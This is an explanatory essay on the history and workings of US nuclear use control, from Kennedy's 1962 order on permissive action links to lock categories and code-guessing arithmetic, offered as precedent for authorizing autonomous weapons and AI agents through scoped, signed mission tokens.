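# Coded Locks and Advance Authority for Nuclear Weapons as a Precedent for Authorizing Autonomous Forces

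## What it means to control the use of a weapon

Use control means the measures that prevent anyone from using a weapon without authorization and allow its use once someone with the authority orders it. Most public knowledge of the subject comes from the United States, which has released more doctrine, testimony and declassified material than any other nuclear power, as the historian Alex Wellerstein (2019) points out in *NC3 Decision Making* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications). From the 1960s the United States fitted coded locks to its nuclear weapons. From the late 1950s its presidents also gave senior commanders written permission to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies without a fresh order, a practice called pre-delegation. Researchers now propose something similar for conventional weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, in which a digitally signed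 message would specify what the weapon may do, where and for how long.

### Authority and ability

The crew of an intercontinental missile operates the weapon but has no right to fire it, because that right belongs to the president. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) calls the right to order use "authority" and the physical means of carrying it out "ability". It compares the nine nuclear-armed states and finds that in most, if not all, of them, authority is held at a much higher level than ability.

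In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. Neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the order, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing. The president first identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes that he reportedly carries on a card. These codes do not unlock the weapons. Staff then turn his choice into a message to the forces, reportedly about 150 characters long. According to *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), the message contains proof that the order is legitimate, the plan he has chosen, the timing, and the codes that unlock missiles and warheads.

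At the end of the chain of command, four officers, two in each of two launch capsules, turn their keys at the same time, though in some circumstances the two officers in a single capsule can launch up to 50 missiles. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, the crews also need a launch code from outside. A crew that decided to fire on its own would have the missile, the keys and the training, but not the code.

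Other states have divided authority and ability differently. Lewis and Tertrais cite an account by the analyst Bruce Blair in which the Soviet president and defence minister had the right to use nuclear weapons, while the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the forces concerned together had the ability to use them.

The United States first kept possession and use of nuclear weapons apart through custody. Wellerstein recounts that President Truman at first kept personal control by leaving the weapons with the civilian agency that made them instead of giving them to the military. That method stops working once soldiers hold the weapons. A rule, a second person or a device then has to stand between possession and use.

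### Always, never and civilian control

The Department of Defense says a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the always/never rule. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it a dilemma, because a measure that helps meet one requirement often makes the other harder to meet.

A launch code that must come from outside stops a crew from launching on its own, but it also stops the crew from carrying out a retaliation the president wanted if an enemy attack destroys the headquarters that sends the code or cuts the radio link. The two-person rule, which requires that no one person be able to complete a critical step alone, has the same drawback on a smaller scale, since one dead or unwilling officer can block a lawful launch. A state that cares most that its weapons "always" launch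 when ordered will loosen such controls. Lewis and Tertrais treat a "dead hand", a system that would ensure a launch even after the political leaders had died, as the extreme case.

During the Cold War, time pressure made the conflict worse. Missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service, that a president who wanted to respond before the warheads landed would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Better communications would ease the conflict, since the same links carry the order and the code. But in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter on pre-delegation, Feaver and Geers judge that a network able to survive every worst case would cost far too much, even if engineers could build it.

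Feaver and Geers turn the dilemma into a trilemma by adding a third demand, that nuclear weapons should be under much stricter civilian control than conventional weapons need. This demand differs from "never", because a general can satisfy "never" and still leave civilians out. Suppose a president has given a general written permission to fire if an attack cuts the general off from Washington. If that happens and the general fires, the use is authorized, but no civilian has judged on the day whether to start or widen a nuclear war.

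Civilian control was a practical worry in the early decades of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein describes an assumption, strongest under Truman, that the military would be more willing than civilian leaders to use them, and he thinks it was probably correct at least through the 1960s. He also notes that civilian control need not mean control by one person, since a rule could require two civilians to agree. The United States gave the authority to one person, the president. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats presidential authority as the American solution, but a precarious one, because presidents may make concessions to military expertise.

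Feaver and Geers explain why pre-delegation strains all of this. Permission to launch is given in advance for cases when contact with political leaders has failed, so the commander who holds it must already have everything he needs to give a valid launch order, with no coded lock in his way. He could therefore also give an order outside the terms of his permission, and nobody below him could tell the difference. In their account, pre-delegation favours "always" at the expense of the other two demands. In its favour, they point out that the president can draw the permission as narrowly as he likes, keeps legal authority, and can take command again when communications return. The president controls the wording of the permission, but at the moment of use he depends on the commander's integrity.

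### Safety, security and use control

The phrase "keeping nuclear weapons safe" covers three concerns. Safety means that an accident does not cause a nuclear detonation. Security means that nobody steals a weapon or gains access to it without permission. Use control deals with deliberate use by someone who has no authority to order it, including someone whose job puts them next to the weapon. American officials group the three under the word "surety", though the Department of Defense admits that the nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of the term.

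A 1961 accident shows the kind of problem that safety covers. A B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. One came down under its parachute with little damage and the other broke apart on impact. Neither exploded. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory, explains that a bomb that falls by accident goes through essentially the same physical conditions as one that a crew drops on purpose, so the fall alone cannot show whether the drop was intended. From the late 1960s, designers added a "unique signal", an electrical pattern that serves as evidence of human intent and that fire, impact or stray current is very unlikely to reproduce.

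Designers chose the unique signal's pattern so that lightning would not produce it by chance. The Department of Defense compares the switch that receives the signal to a combination lock, but the signal has a different purpose from the code for a use-control lock, which is chosen so that a person will not know it. Because the signal guards against chance events, the safety standard is a probability. Before the enabling signals arrive, the chance of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a million per credible accident. Under normal conditions, before the enabling and arming signals arrive, it must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. No comparable figure makes sense for a dishonest officer, who does not act at random.

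Security relies on fences, sensors, guards and staff screening. If those fail, the standing instruction is to take any action necessary to regain control of the weapon at once. The two-person rule is partly a security measure. It requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other. The rule also serves use control when it applies to turning launch keys, so security and use control overlap in practice.

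Protections against accidents and against deliberate misuse also developed at different speeds. A military commission concluded in the late 1950s that weapons needed more protection against accidents, but Donnell reports that only minor changes followed, most of them meant to prevent deliberate misuse by an enemy or an insider. A weapon from those years could gain a control against a rogue officer while its behavior in a fire remained poorly understood.

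### Two kinds of code, two places for a lock

The term "the nuclear codes" in news reports covers two kinds of code. Authentication codes, such as those on the president's card, prove that an order comes from a person entitled to give it. Enable codes, which unlock missiles and warheads, are included in the message sent to the forces.

An authentication code protects an honest crew from an impostor. The crew compares the code in the message with the one in its safe and ignores the message if they differ, but a dishonest crew can skip the comparison. An enable code restrains the crew itself, because the equipment does not respond without the right number. Where people keep the enable codes therefore matters as much as the lock, since only a procedure prevents a launch by a crew that has the code in its own safe.

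Locks also differ in where they are installed. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into or fitted to the nuclear weapon, and nobody can arm the weapon until the lock receives the right code. A launch-enable system is a coded lock on a missile's launch equipment. The Department of Defense uses "PAL" more broadly, for a device that precludes "arming and/or launching", and Lewis and Tertrais at one point use the term for use-control systems in general.

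A lock on the launch equipment stops a crew from launching the missile, but only a lock inside the warhead stays with the warhead if a thief removes it. Protection also varied between forces and over time. American missile submarines were the last to receive devices that prevented a launch without a coded order from outside, and this happened only around 1997, according to Lewis and Tertrais.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

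All of these codes are secret keys, numbers that give power to whoever knows them. In the simplest arrangement, both ends hold the same number and compare. Because the end that checks the number also holds it, someone who captures and opens a radio or lock of this type may learn enough to forge the next order.

A digital signature avoids this by using two linked numbers. The signer keeps one, the private key, and hands out the other, the public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. But they cannot in practice use the public key to produce a valid signature for a new message, so capturing a drone that held only that key would not help an enemy forge orders.

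According to *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on protecting robots that language models control, a valid signature proves that the holder of the signing key approved the message and that nobody changed it afterwards. It does not prove that the mission is safe, that its author wrote it correctly, or that the person using the key is its rightful holder. It also gives no protection if the permission is too broad. In the terms above, a signature helps with use control but not with safety.

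An authorization token is a signed message that grants a limited permission. Its scope states what the machine may do, where and against what, and its expiry states when the permission ends. Software engineers already design such tokens for AI agents. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes one for agents that attack computer networks to test them. The token lists the machines and addresses the agent may touch, the most drastic action allowed, the validity period and the operator's identity. The system checks every action against the token before executing it, and the token can never widen the scope during a run.

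Not every design includes that check. *HDP* (2026) describes a token that records which human authorized an AI agent and for what, and that expires after 24 hours by default. The protocol "provides the record, not the enforcement", and leaves the surrounding application to compare the agent's actions with the permission. Such a token resembles an authentication code. It resembles an enable code only when the machine also contains an enforcement point, a component that checks the token and can physically block the action if the check fails.

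The proposals for weapons are recent. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, defines lethal autonomous weapons systems as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has switched them on. "Autonomous force" is somewhat broader here and covers conventional weapons or vehicles that can select and carry out actions, including attacks, without a human command for each one. If no human approves each attack, any human decision has to come earlier. *Meaningful human command* (2023) therefore proposes "advance control directives", which commanders would prepare before deployment so that command and responsibility would not depend on constant direct control.

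*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to specifying a mechanism. Its plan for defence would set the area, period and classes of target before each mission, and a component on the machine would enforce those limits. The machine would have no authority beyond them, whether or not headquarters could still reach it. For designated kinds of attack, several officers would each have to consent before the system could proceed, a requirement similar to the two-person rule. The plan is still a proposal, and the paper lists a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation among its open questions.

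A mission token that works without contact is a form of pre-delegation, because a human grants permission before knowing the exact circumstances of its use. The token is also an enable code if an enforcement point checks it. American nuclear practice kept the written permission and the code separate, and the two sometimes worked against each other. A token would combine them in one message, sent to a machine instead of a general. What does the nuclear record teach about authorizing autonomous forces by signed token?

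## Why the United States put coded locks on its weapons in Europe

The United States first ordered coded locks for weapons it had placed within reach of its allies. Under NATO sharing arrangements, European forces operated the aircraft and missiles while the United States supplied the nuclear warheads. American law required the warheads to remain in American custody until fighting began, so American soldiers stayed with them. By January 1961 the United States had sent about 500 warheads to Europe for allied forces, according to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), a memorandum of a meeting between administration officials and members of Congress.

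### Custody in name only

American custody of a warhead was clear while it sat in an American storage site, but became less so once allied squadrons put aircraft on quick reaction alert, with bombs loaded and pilots ready to take off at short notice. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the need for quick reaction and swift release was in no way compatible with protection against an accidental detonation or launch.

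In December 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for Congress, inspected the arrangements in Europe. Representative Chet Holifield, who led a subcommittee of five, sent its findings to President Kennedy on 15 February 1961, less than four weeks after Kennedy took office. In his letter, Holifield reported visits to more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from the United Kingdom to Turkey (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961).

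Holifield called the custody system "fictional" and warned of unauthorized use and accidental detonations. He singled out the bases in Italy and Turkey for Jupiter, an American intermediate-range ballistic missile. He also complained that the Department of Defense had not given the committee legally required information on NATO arrangements. The subcommittee wanted new means of arming and disarming weapons to prevent misuse, but it had not settled on a lock. It listed six possible custody arrangements for discussion, ranging from complete American possession to handing weapons over to individual allies.

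Harold Agnew went with the committee as scientific adviser. He was a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had flown on the Hiroshima mission as an observer and later became the laboratory's director (Garwin, 2015, *Harold M. Agnew*). Gizmodo quotes an account of the trip by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In that account, Agnew noticed German fighter-bombers armed with American nuclear weapons at one airbase and judged that the German pilots had virtual control of them. He asked the young American soldier guarding the weapons what he would do if the pilots came running out to take off and nobody had told him they had permission.

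The soldier was not sure. Agnew advised him to disable the bombs with his gun: "shoot at those things and don't worry about it." Agnew told the story years later, so the quotation may not be exact. But the scene fits Holifield's complaint. The pilots were able to use the bombs without authorization from Washington, and only one uncertain sentry was there to stop them.

Kennedy wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. Members of the Joint Committee also asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), which reprints the archive's document summaries. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more warheads to allied forces while officials studied the problem.

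### A switch designed for accidents

The lock was adapted from an existing device that its inventor had designed to prevent accidents. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) recounts this history from inside Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. In the late 1950s, Sandia was fitting warheads with environmental sensing devices, which are switches that keep the arming circuit open until the weapon has experienced conditions that only a real delivery produces, such as the forces of a missile's flight. An accident in a storage bunker does not produce those conditions, so the circuit stays open.

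This method could not protect atomic demolition munitions, because soldiers carry them to a place and leave them there, which gives a sensor nothing distinctive to detect. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, therefore invented an electromechanical switch that closed only after it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The pulses, which formed a code that was not secret, took the place of the missing flight forces.

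Two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described the switch to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. After his return from Europe, Agnew connected it with the custody problem. If only the Americans knew the series of pulses, a pilot who took off without permission would be carrying a bomb he could not arm. Keeping the pulses secret turned a safety device into a use-control device, with little change to the switch.

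### Objections from the services

Three high-level committees studied the idea over the following year. Marvin Stern, an official in the Pentagon's research office, chaired the first in the spring of 1961, and Earle Partridge, a retired general, led another that summer. The agency that managed nuclear weapons for the armed forces did a further study that winter. According to Stevens, some of the studies recommended no new hardware because their members believed physical security was enough.

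The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed with the sceptics and concluded that the program for weapons in Europe needed no changes, not even the one Stern had put forward. The reprint in OpEdNews quotes an official named Pender, who was not surprised by the conclusion but was disturbed by the tone. It left him feeling that units equipped with nuclear weapons would use them in a conflict when and how they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

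Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, gives two reasons why the military strongly opposed the locks. Officers resented the idea that the country could not trust its own forces, and they feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. Bellovin, a computer security researcher, was investigating a claim that Kennedy's order on the locks later led to the invention of public-key cryptography.

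One worry about reliability was that the lock itself could break. The other was the always/never dilemma, since even a working lock could block a lawful order if the code did not arrive. The services had made a similar argument in the 1940s, when the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the weapons. General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the military's liaison committee with the Commission, wrote that the armed forces needed actual custody of completed weapons to be prepared at all times. By 1959 the military had won custody of the weapons at its own storage sites. Two years later, civilians were proposing locks that would take back some of the control that custody had given it.

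During the 1961 studies the services insisted on calling the device a "permissive action link", and all accounts agree that they got their way. The accounts differ on the earlier name. Stevens gives it as "prescribed action link", Bellovin as "prohibited action link", and others as "proscribed action link". "Proscribed" and "prohibited" both mean forbidden, but "prescribed" means nearly the opposite, so either "prescribed" or "proscribed" may be a slip for the other. The new name described the lock as something that allowed officers to use a weapon, although it still blocked the arming circuit until someone entered the code.

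### Wiesner's memorandum

In the spring of 1962 Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to work out what locks would cost and how soon the country could have them. Wiesner consulted the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense and replied on 29 May. His memorandum is part of the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

Wiesner began by listing four possible aims for a lock, from the least to the most technically difficult. The first was to guard against "an individual psychotic". The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, which was Holifield's concern. The third was to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat. The fourth was to keep an organized group or a foreign power from using a weapon it had seized by force.

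He thought existing measures already gave some protection against a deranged individual. He also warned that no available lock could fully protect a seized weapon, because captors would have time to bypass it. Engineers would first have to develop a way for the weapon to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

He proposed different equipment for different weapons. Most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that accepted a preset numerical code. As an interim measure, bombs that could not easily take that lock would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part that the crew had to insert before the bomb would work. Custodians would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for artillery shells and short-range missiles, in safes that could destroy their contents. He proposed no specific hardware for the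 Davy Crockett, a small missile that might go to the front line.

Wiesner answered the objection about readiness by arguing that a unit waiting for an order to fire must already have a working link to headquarters, and that any link that can carry the order can also carry the code for the lock. The lock therefore makes a unit that obeys the rules only slightly more dependent on communications. This argument does not cover pre-delegation, which is meant for units that have lost contact.

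His other answer was that people at any level of command could hold the numbers. If necessary, headquarters could release a number to the American custodian in the field. The weapon would then be as ready as one without a lock but, as Wiesner acknowledged, under no better control. A custodian who had the number could still refuse an allied pilot, but someone could force him to open the lock. The lock therefore improved control only while the government withheld the number from the custodian, a decision it could reverse at any time.

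He was more confident about mechanical reliability. He believed experts now generally agreed that the devices, being simple, would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. He expected the devices to give further and "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to deter unauthorized use by the forces that held the weapons.

The president still had to decide which weapons would get locks. He could choose every weapon or only the most dangerous ones, allied weapons only or American ones too, and he could include or leave out weapons based in Britain. Wiesner combined these choices into five alternatives.

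| Alternative | Weapons that would receive locks | Estimated completion |
|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert (four aircraft per squadron) | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, including those for British delivery systems based in Britain | December 1963 |
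| IV | All weapons for allied forces, and American weapons committed and sent to NATO, except those on American delivery systems based in Britain | March 1964 |
| V | All weapons for allied forces and all American weapons committed and sent to NATO, including those based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 |

The Atomic Energy Commission estimated the total cost at $2.9 million for Alternative I and about $23 million for Alternative V. Wiesner considered even the larger sum relatively small. He concluded that Kennedy could choose on policy grounds alone, without having to base the decision on cost or engineering.

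### Kennedy's order

Kennedy signed the order on 6 June 1962, eight days after Wiesner's memorandum. He chose Alternative V, under which the government would buy "appropriate devices" for all nuclear weapons sent or to be sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. He told the Secretary of Defense to submit an installation schedule and to consult the Secretary of State on the political problems caused by having some weapons for American forces and others for allies. He also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks, as Wiesner had recommended.

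The order gives no reason for including American forces, although the congressional inspectors had mainly complained about weapons in allied hands. Wiesner's memorandum suggests one, since he counted American troops among the people who might use a weapon without permission in a crisis. Diplomacy may also have played a part, because the allies would have taken locks on their weapons alone as a sign that Washington distrusted only them. Bundy had told the Joint Committee a month earlier that NATO forces with the same missions should preferably have the same kinds of weapons, though he conceded that this was not an absolute rule.

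Kennedy had already decided to resume weapons deliveries to allied forces when he signed the order, and the order did not make the locks a condition for sending more. Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, explained the decision to the Joint Committee on 1 May. The Pentagon had proposed about 1,000 additional warheads for strike aircraft, battlefield weapons and air defense. This would give allied forces roughly 1,580 by 1 July, about three times the earlier number.

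Kennedy attached conditions. Allied forces would receive only the lower-yield versions of two-stage weapons, and no aircraft on quick reaction alert, allied or American, would carry two-stage weapons. Turkish strike aircraft would receive no weapons for the time being. Installing locks would have top priority, starting with the Jupiter missiles. But when Holifield asked about timing, Gilpatric told him the new warheads would go to Europe before the locks were ready.

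Gilpatric defended this order of events by pointing to promises already made. The United States had sold its allies aircraft and missiles that needed nuclear warheads, and he admitted that this had put "the cart before the horse". Another official warned that the allies would accuse the United States of bad faith if it withheld the warheads. Bundy feared that NATO might break up into separate national nuclear forces. Senator Henry Jackson, unpersuaded, regarded the deliveries as spreading nuclear weapons to more countries and wanted allied strike aircraft to carry conventional bombs instead.

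When a member of the committee's staff asked about publicizing American custody of the weapons on alert aircraft, officials replied that they had already done so in general terms but did not want to give details until the locks had made custody more effective. With that answer, they came close to conceding what Holifield had written fifteen months earlier.

### How commanders came to accept the locks

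According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks because they could then station short-range nuclear weapons closer to the front. A weapon near the border between East and West Germany would be useful early in a war, but an advancing Soviet army might capture it in the first hours and use it. A lock reduced the risk that a captured weapon would be used.

Before the locks arrived, the main protection against capture was to destroy the weapons. Stevens describes the procedure in a 1961 manual. Troops would fasten explosive charges to the outside of the weapons and detonate the charges just before the enemy arrived, or burn the weapons with fuel as a last resort. In the middle of a retreat, soldiers had to judge how long they could keep weapons they might still need before the enemy captured them. A lock protects a weapon without anyone having to make that judgment.

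The argument had a weakness that was already clear from Wiesner's memorandum. Of the aims set for them, the first locks were least effective at protecting a weapon after its capture. Bellovin also reports that a skilled person could bypass the early models, though with difficulty. If commanders moved weapons forward because of the locks, they were relying on weak protection, at least until better models arrived, and a measure meant to reduce the risk of unauthorized use could have put more weapons where an enemy might seize them. Bellovin makes the claim about the generals in a single line of a talk and does not name any of them, so it is better evidence that people made the argument than of how many officers it convinced.

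Stevens describes the military's change of mind as slower and less complete. Cotter and Smith went to Europe to help officers devise a system for managing the codes, and two other Sandia engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, later took over from them. The lock equipment's batteries and chargers had begun to develop faults, which gave units in the field a practical reason to dislike it. Flynn and Ives helped the troops with equipment and procedures and passed their complaints to the designers. Stevens says this calmed some but not all of the military's "extreme resentment".

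### The pace of installation

Work on Jupiter began before Kennedy signed the general order. Sandia's *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* (1968) dates the request for a device to prevent unauthorized detonation to 24 April 1962. Sandia released the design on 25 September, and within four days technicians had converted two warheads. The conversion replaced a pack of inertial switches with a pack of coded switches and added 12 pounds to the warhead.

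To meet the date, Sandia got permission to depart from its normal procedures. Factories built the parts from development drawings instead of production drawings, and the design group itself decided whether to accept them. As a safeguard, technicians tested every part instead of a sample wherever they could. The converted warhead also had less redundancy. It lacked the earlier version's cross-connections between the sensing switches in its electrical channels, so the failure of any one switch would disable a channel. The warhead could still work through another channel, but the officers who worried about reliability had reason to. Wiesner's assurance on that subject was somewhat too strong, at least for the first weapon to receive a lock.

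In March 1963 the National Security Council gave the locks for NATO weapons the highest national priority (*Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). By August the government was also considering locks for Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, but the Department of Defense put off that decision until a feasibility report was ready (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a letter of 22 July 1964 from the Deputy Secretary of Defense to Bundy about the "modified installation" of locks on various weapons systems. Officials were therefore still adjusting the plan a few weeks before Wiesner's estimated finish date for the whole European program.

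Accounts differ on how quickly the locks spread. Stevens, who spent his career at Sandia, writes that units received the first conversion kits about seven months after the money became available, and he praises this as a remarkable feat. Bellovin thinks installation was not that quick. He reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, twelve years after the order, and that two branches of one country's armed forces apparently confronted each other over American nuclear weapons that year.

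The two accounts are compatible, because Stevens describes the first kits and Bellovin the last weapons. An emergency program can convert a few warheads of one type in months but take many years to convert every shell, bomb and missile in several countries. The evidence for the later years is thin, though, because Bellovin's slides give no source for the 1974 claim and do not specify which of the two countries held the unlocked weapons.

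The kind of lock matters as well as the number. In 1962 Wiesner proposed mechanical combination locks only as a stopgap and urged the government to develop an electronic lock inside the weapon. According to Bellovin, mechanical combination locks still made up half of all American permissive action links in 1981.

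## How the lock in a warhead works

The United States keeps the designs of its permissive action links secret. Public knowledge comes from censored official histories, a few declassified papers, and outsiders who have tried to deduce the rest.

### From the code to the arming circuit

The electromechanical lock of the 1960s consisted of a controller, a portable electronic box that soldiers plugged into the weapon, and a coded switch inside the weapon, where they could not easily reach it. According to Stevens, the switch was normally open, leaving a gap in the warhead's arming circuit. A soldier entered the number he had received, and the controller sent it to the switch as electrical pulses. If the pulses matched the preset number, the switch closed the gap. Otherwise, the gap remained and nobody could arm the weapon.

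The right enable code lets the crew use the weapon but does not set it off. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), the weapon must still receive an arming signal, and its environmental sensors must then detect a real delivery.

The early equipment was bulky. Sandia's demonstration set weighed about 25 pounds with its controller and batteries. Stevens recalls that it travelled as hand luggage on flights between Albuquerque and Washington, where engineers showed it to civilian and military agencies.

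### The categories

American engineers labelled successive versions of the lock with letters. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists them as follows, with no Category E.

| Category | Type of lock | Code | After wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mechanical combination lock | Combination set on the lock | No limit listed |
| A | Electromechanical switch | Four digits | No limit listed |
| B | Coded switch that a crew can operate from the ground or from the aircraft | Four digits | In later versions, lockout until someone resets the lock |
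| C | Coded switch | One code of six digits | Lockout after a limited number of tries |
| D | Coded switch | Several codes of six digits | Lockout after a limited number of tries |
| F | Coded switch | Several codes of twelve digits | Lockout after a limited number of tries |

Soldiers had to open a Category A lock on the ground before they could commit the weapon to its target. On a bomb carried by an aircraft, such a lock would have forced commanders to release the code before takeoff, and the bomb would have flown unlocked. A Category B lock let the crew enter the code from the cockpit, so the bomb could stay locked until later in the mission.

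Category D and F locks accept several codes with different functions. Bellovin lists codes for arming different groups of weapons, disarming, testing the lock and changing its settings. A Category D lock can hold six unlock codes, any one of which permits arming. If a group of weapons shares one of these codes, headquarters can unlock the group with that code and leave other weapons locked. If each lock held only one code, headquarters would have to either give every weapon its own code, and send a long message to unlock many of them, or give many weapons the same code, and unlock them all at once.

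The lock can also enforce the two-person rule. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes permissive action links that need two different codes, entered at or near the same time, so that no one person can arm the weapon. Splitting one code between two people has a similar effect but gives less protection against either of them acting alone. Someone who knows half of a six-digit code has only 1,000 possibilities left to try, compared with a million for a twelve-digit code.

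### The arithmetic of guessing

How well a four-digit code protects a warhead depends on how many guesses the lock allows, as with a bank card PIN.

Suppose that a code has *d* decimal digits, so that there are *N* = 10^*d* possible codes, and that the lock allows *k* tries. A person who knows nothing about the code and never repeats a guess will fail on every try with probability

(*N* − 1)/*N* × (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *k*)/(*N* − *k* + 1) = (*N* − *k*)/*N*.

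Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the fraction on the right. The chance of success is therefore *k*/*N*, which is *k*/10^4 for four digits, *k*/10^6 for six and *k*/10^12 for twelve. If the lock accepts *m* different unlock codes, the chance is roughly *m* times as large.

Public descriptions of the locks mention a limit on the number of tries but do not say what it is. The table assumes ten. It also shows how long trying every code would take without a limit, first by hand at one guess every ten seconds and then on an electronic copy of the checking device at a million guesses a second.

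| Digits | Chance of success in ten tries | Every code, by hand | Every code, on a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | About 28 hours | One hundredth of a second |
| 6 | 1 in 100,000 | About 116 days | One second |
| 12 | 1 in 100 billion | About 317,000 years | About 12 days |

Someone who tries every possible code in turn will, on average, find the right one halfway through. If the lock allows unlimited tries, they would probably find a four-digit code within a day. With a limit of ten tries, the same code would stop 999 out of 1,000 guessers, so the limit adds more security than two extra digits would.

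As the last column shows, a short code needs more protection than a limit on tries, because the limit applies only to someone using the real lock. An attacker who could read out and reproduce the checker's contents could guess on a computer without any limit, and would find even a twelve-digit code in less than two weeks. The designers of a short-code lock therefore have to make the checker impossible to copy or make sure that a copy would be useless. Modern cryptographic keys are long enough to survive such a search, but a twelve-digit code is equivalent to a key of only about 40 bits.

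The limit on tries applies to each lock separately, so the chance of opening at least one lock by guessing grows with the number of locks. If 100 locks have different four-digit codes and each allows ten tries, that chance is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. This matters little for nuclear weapons, because nobody is likely to steal a hundred of them, but it would matter for any cheap device that an army fields in large numbers.

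A limit on tries can also lock out the lawful user, and this form of the always/never dilemma can be calculated. If a crew under stress mistypes the code 5 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, a limit of three tries will lock it out about once in 8,000 attempts. A limit of five lowers that to about once in 3 million, while a stranger's chance of guessing a six-digit code rises only from three in a million to five in a million. A few extra tries therefore help the crew far more than they help a stranger. Extra tries do not help a crew that has received or copied down the wrong code, because it will make the same mistake every time.

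All of these figures assume a randomly chosen code and a guesser who knows nothing about it. They do not apply to an insider who has seen the code, or to someone who ignores it and attacks the device. Stevens defines use control as the chance that an adversary could produce a nuclear detonation after physical security has failed, but he adds that this chance depends on the particular threat and cannot meaningfully be expressed as a number.

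### Protecting the lock itself

Wiesner had urged research into weapons that would destroy themselves if anyone tried to bypass the lock. The Livermore weapons laboratory began this research, and Sandia took it over in mid-1963. The result combined a lock with a defence of that lock, and the engineers called it a permissive arming and protection system.

The engineers started without a performance specification, which was unusual in weapons work. Stevens explains that nobody had defined the threats or the proper responses to them. An engineer designing a part to survive a fire can look up how hot fuel burns, but there is no reference for what a thief might know, which tools he might bring or how long he would have.

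Sandia therefore assigned people to play the thief. Its engineers called this "blackhatting" and the designers "whitehats". In an early trial, Sandia gave a prototype of the first coded switch to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. Its specialists tried for about two weeks to find the code and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the Sandia group that had developed the switch, was not satisfied and found a way himself. Stevens concludes that close knowledge of the technology may matter more in such tests than independence from the designers.

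By late 1965 the engineers had finished the advanced work, but no customer had asked for it. Sandia shelved the technology and moved the blackhat team to other projects. Later weapons received this kind of protection. Bellovin describes a tamper-resistant skin around the critical parts and a weapon that permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes. The Nuclear Weapon Archive mentions a lockout that lasts "until reset" for one version, so the response probably varied between models. Both descriptions could also fit the same weapon, since one that troops can no longer use may still be repairable at the factory.

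Bellovin writes that the newest lock, Category F, appears impossible to bypass. He relies on open literature, so this shows only that he found no public evidence of a weakness. Kane's experience with the first switch is a reason to be cautious about any such judgment by an outsider.

Tamper protection also gives the weapon a new way to fail. A fault in the protective system, rough handling or a series of wrong entries could disable a weapon that the president wants to use. A saboteur who could not arm the weapon might still disable it. The ability to disable a weapon is an advantage when an enemy is about to capture it. Sandia's engineers also developed command disablement, which lets custodians temporarily disable part of a weapon. They can use it instead of the explosive charges and fuel fires in the 1961 manual, and they can do so without being certain that the weapon will be captured.

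### A pattern that need not be secret

The unique signal, which protects against accidents, is easy to confuse with a permissive action link because both keep a switch open until a particular sequence arrives. According to Bellovin, however, the unique signal's pattern is unclassified.

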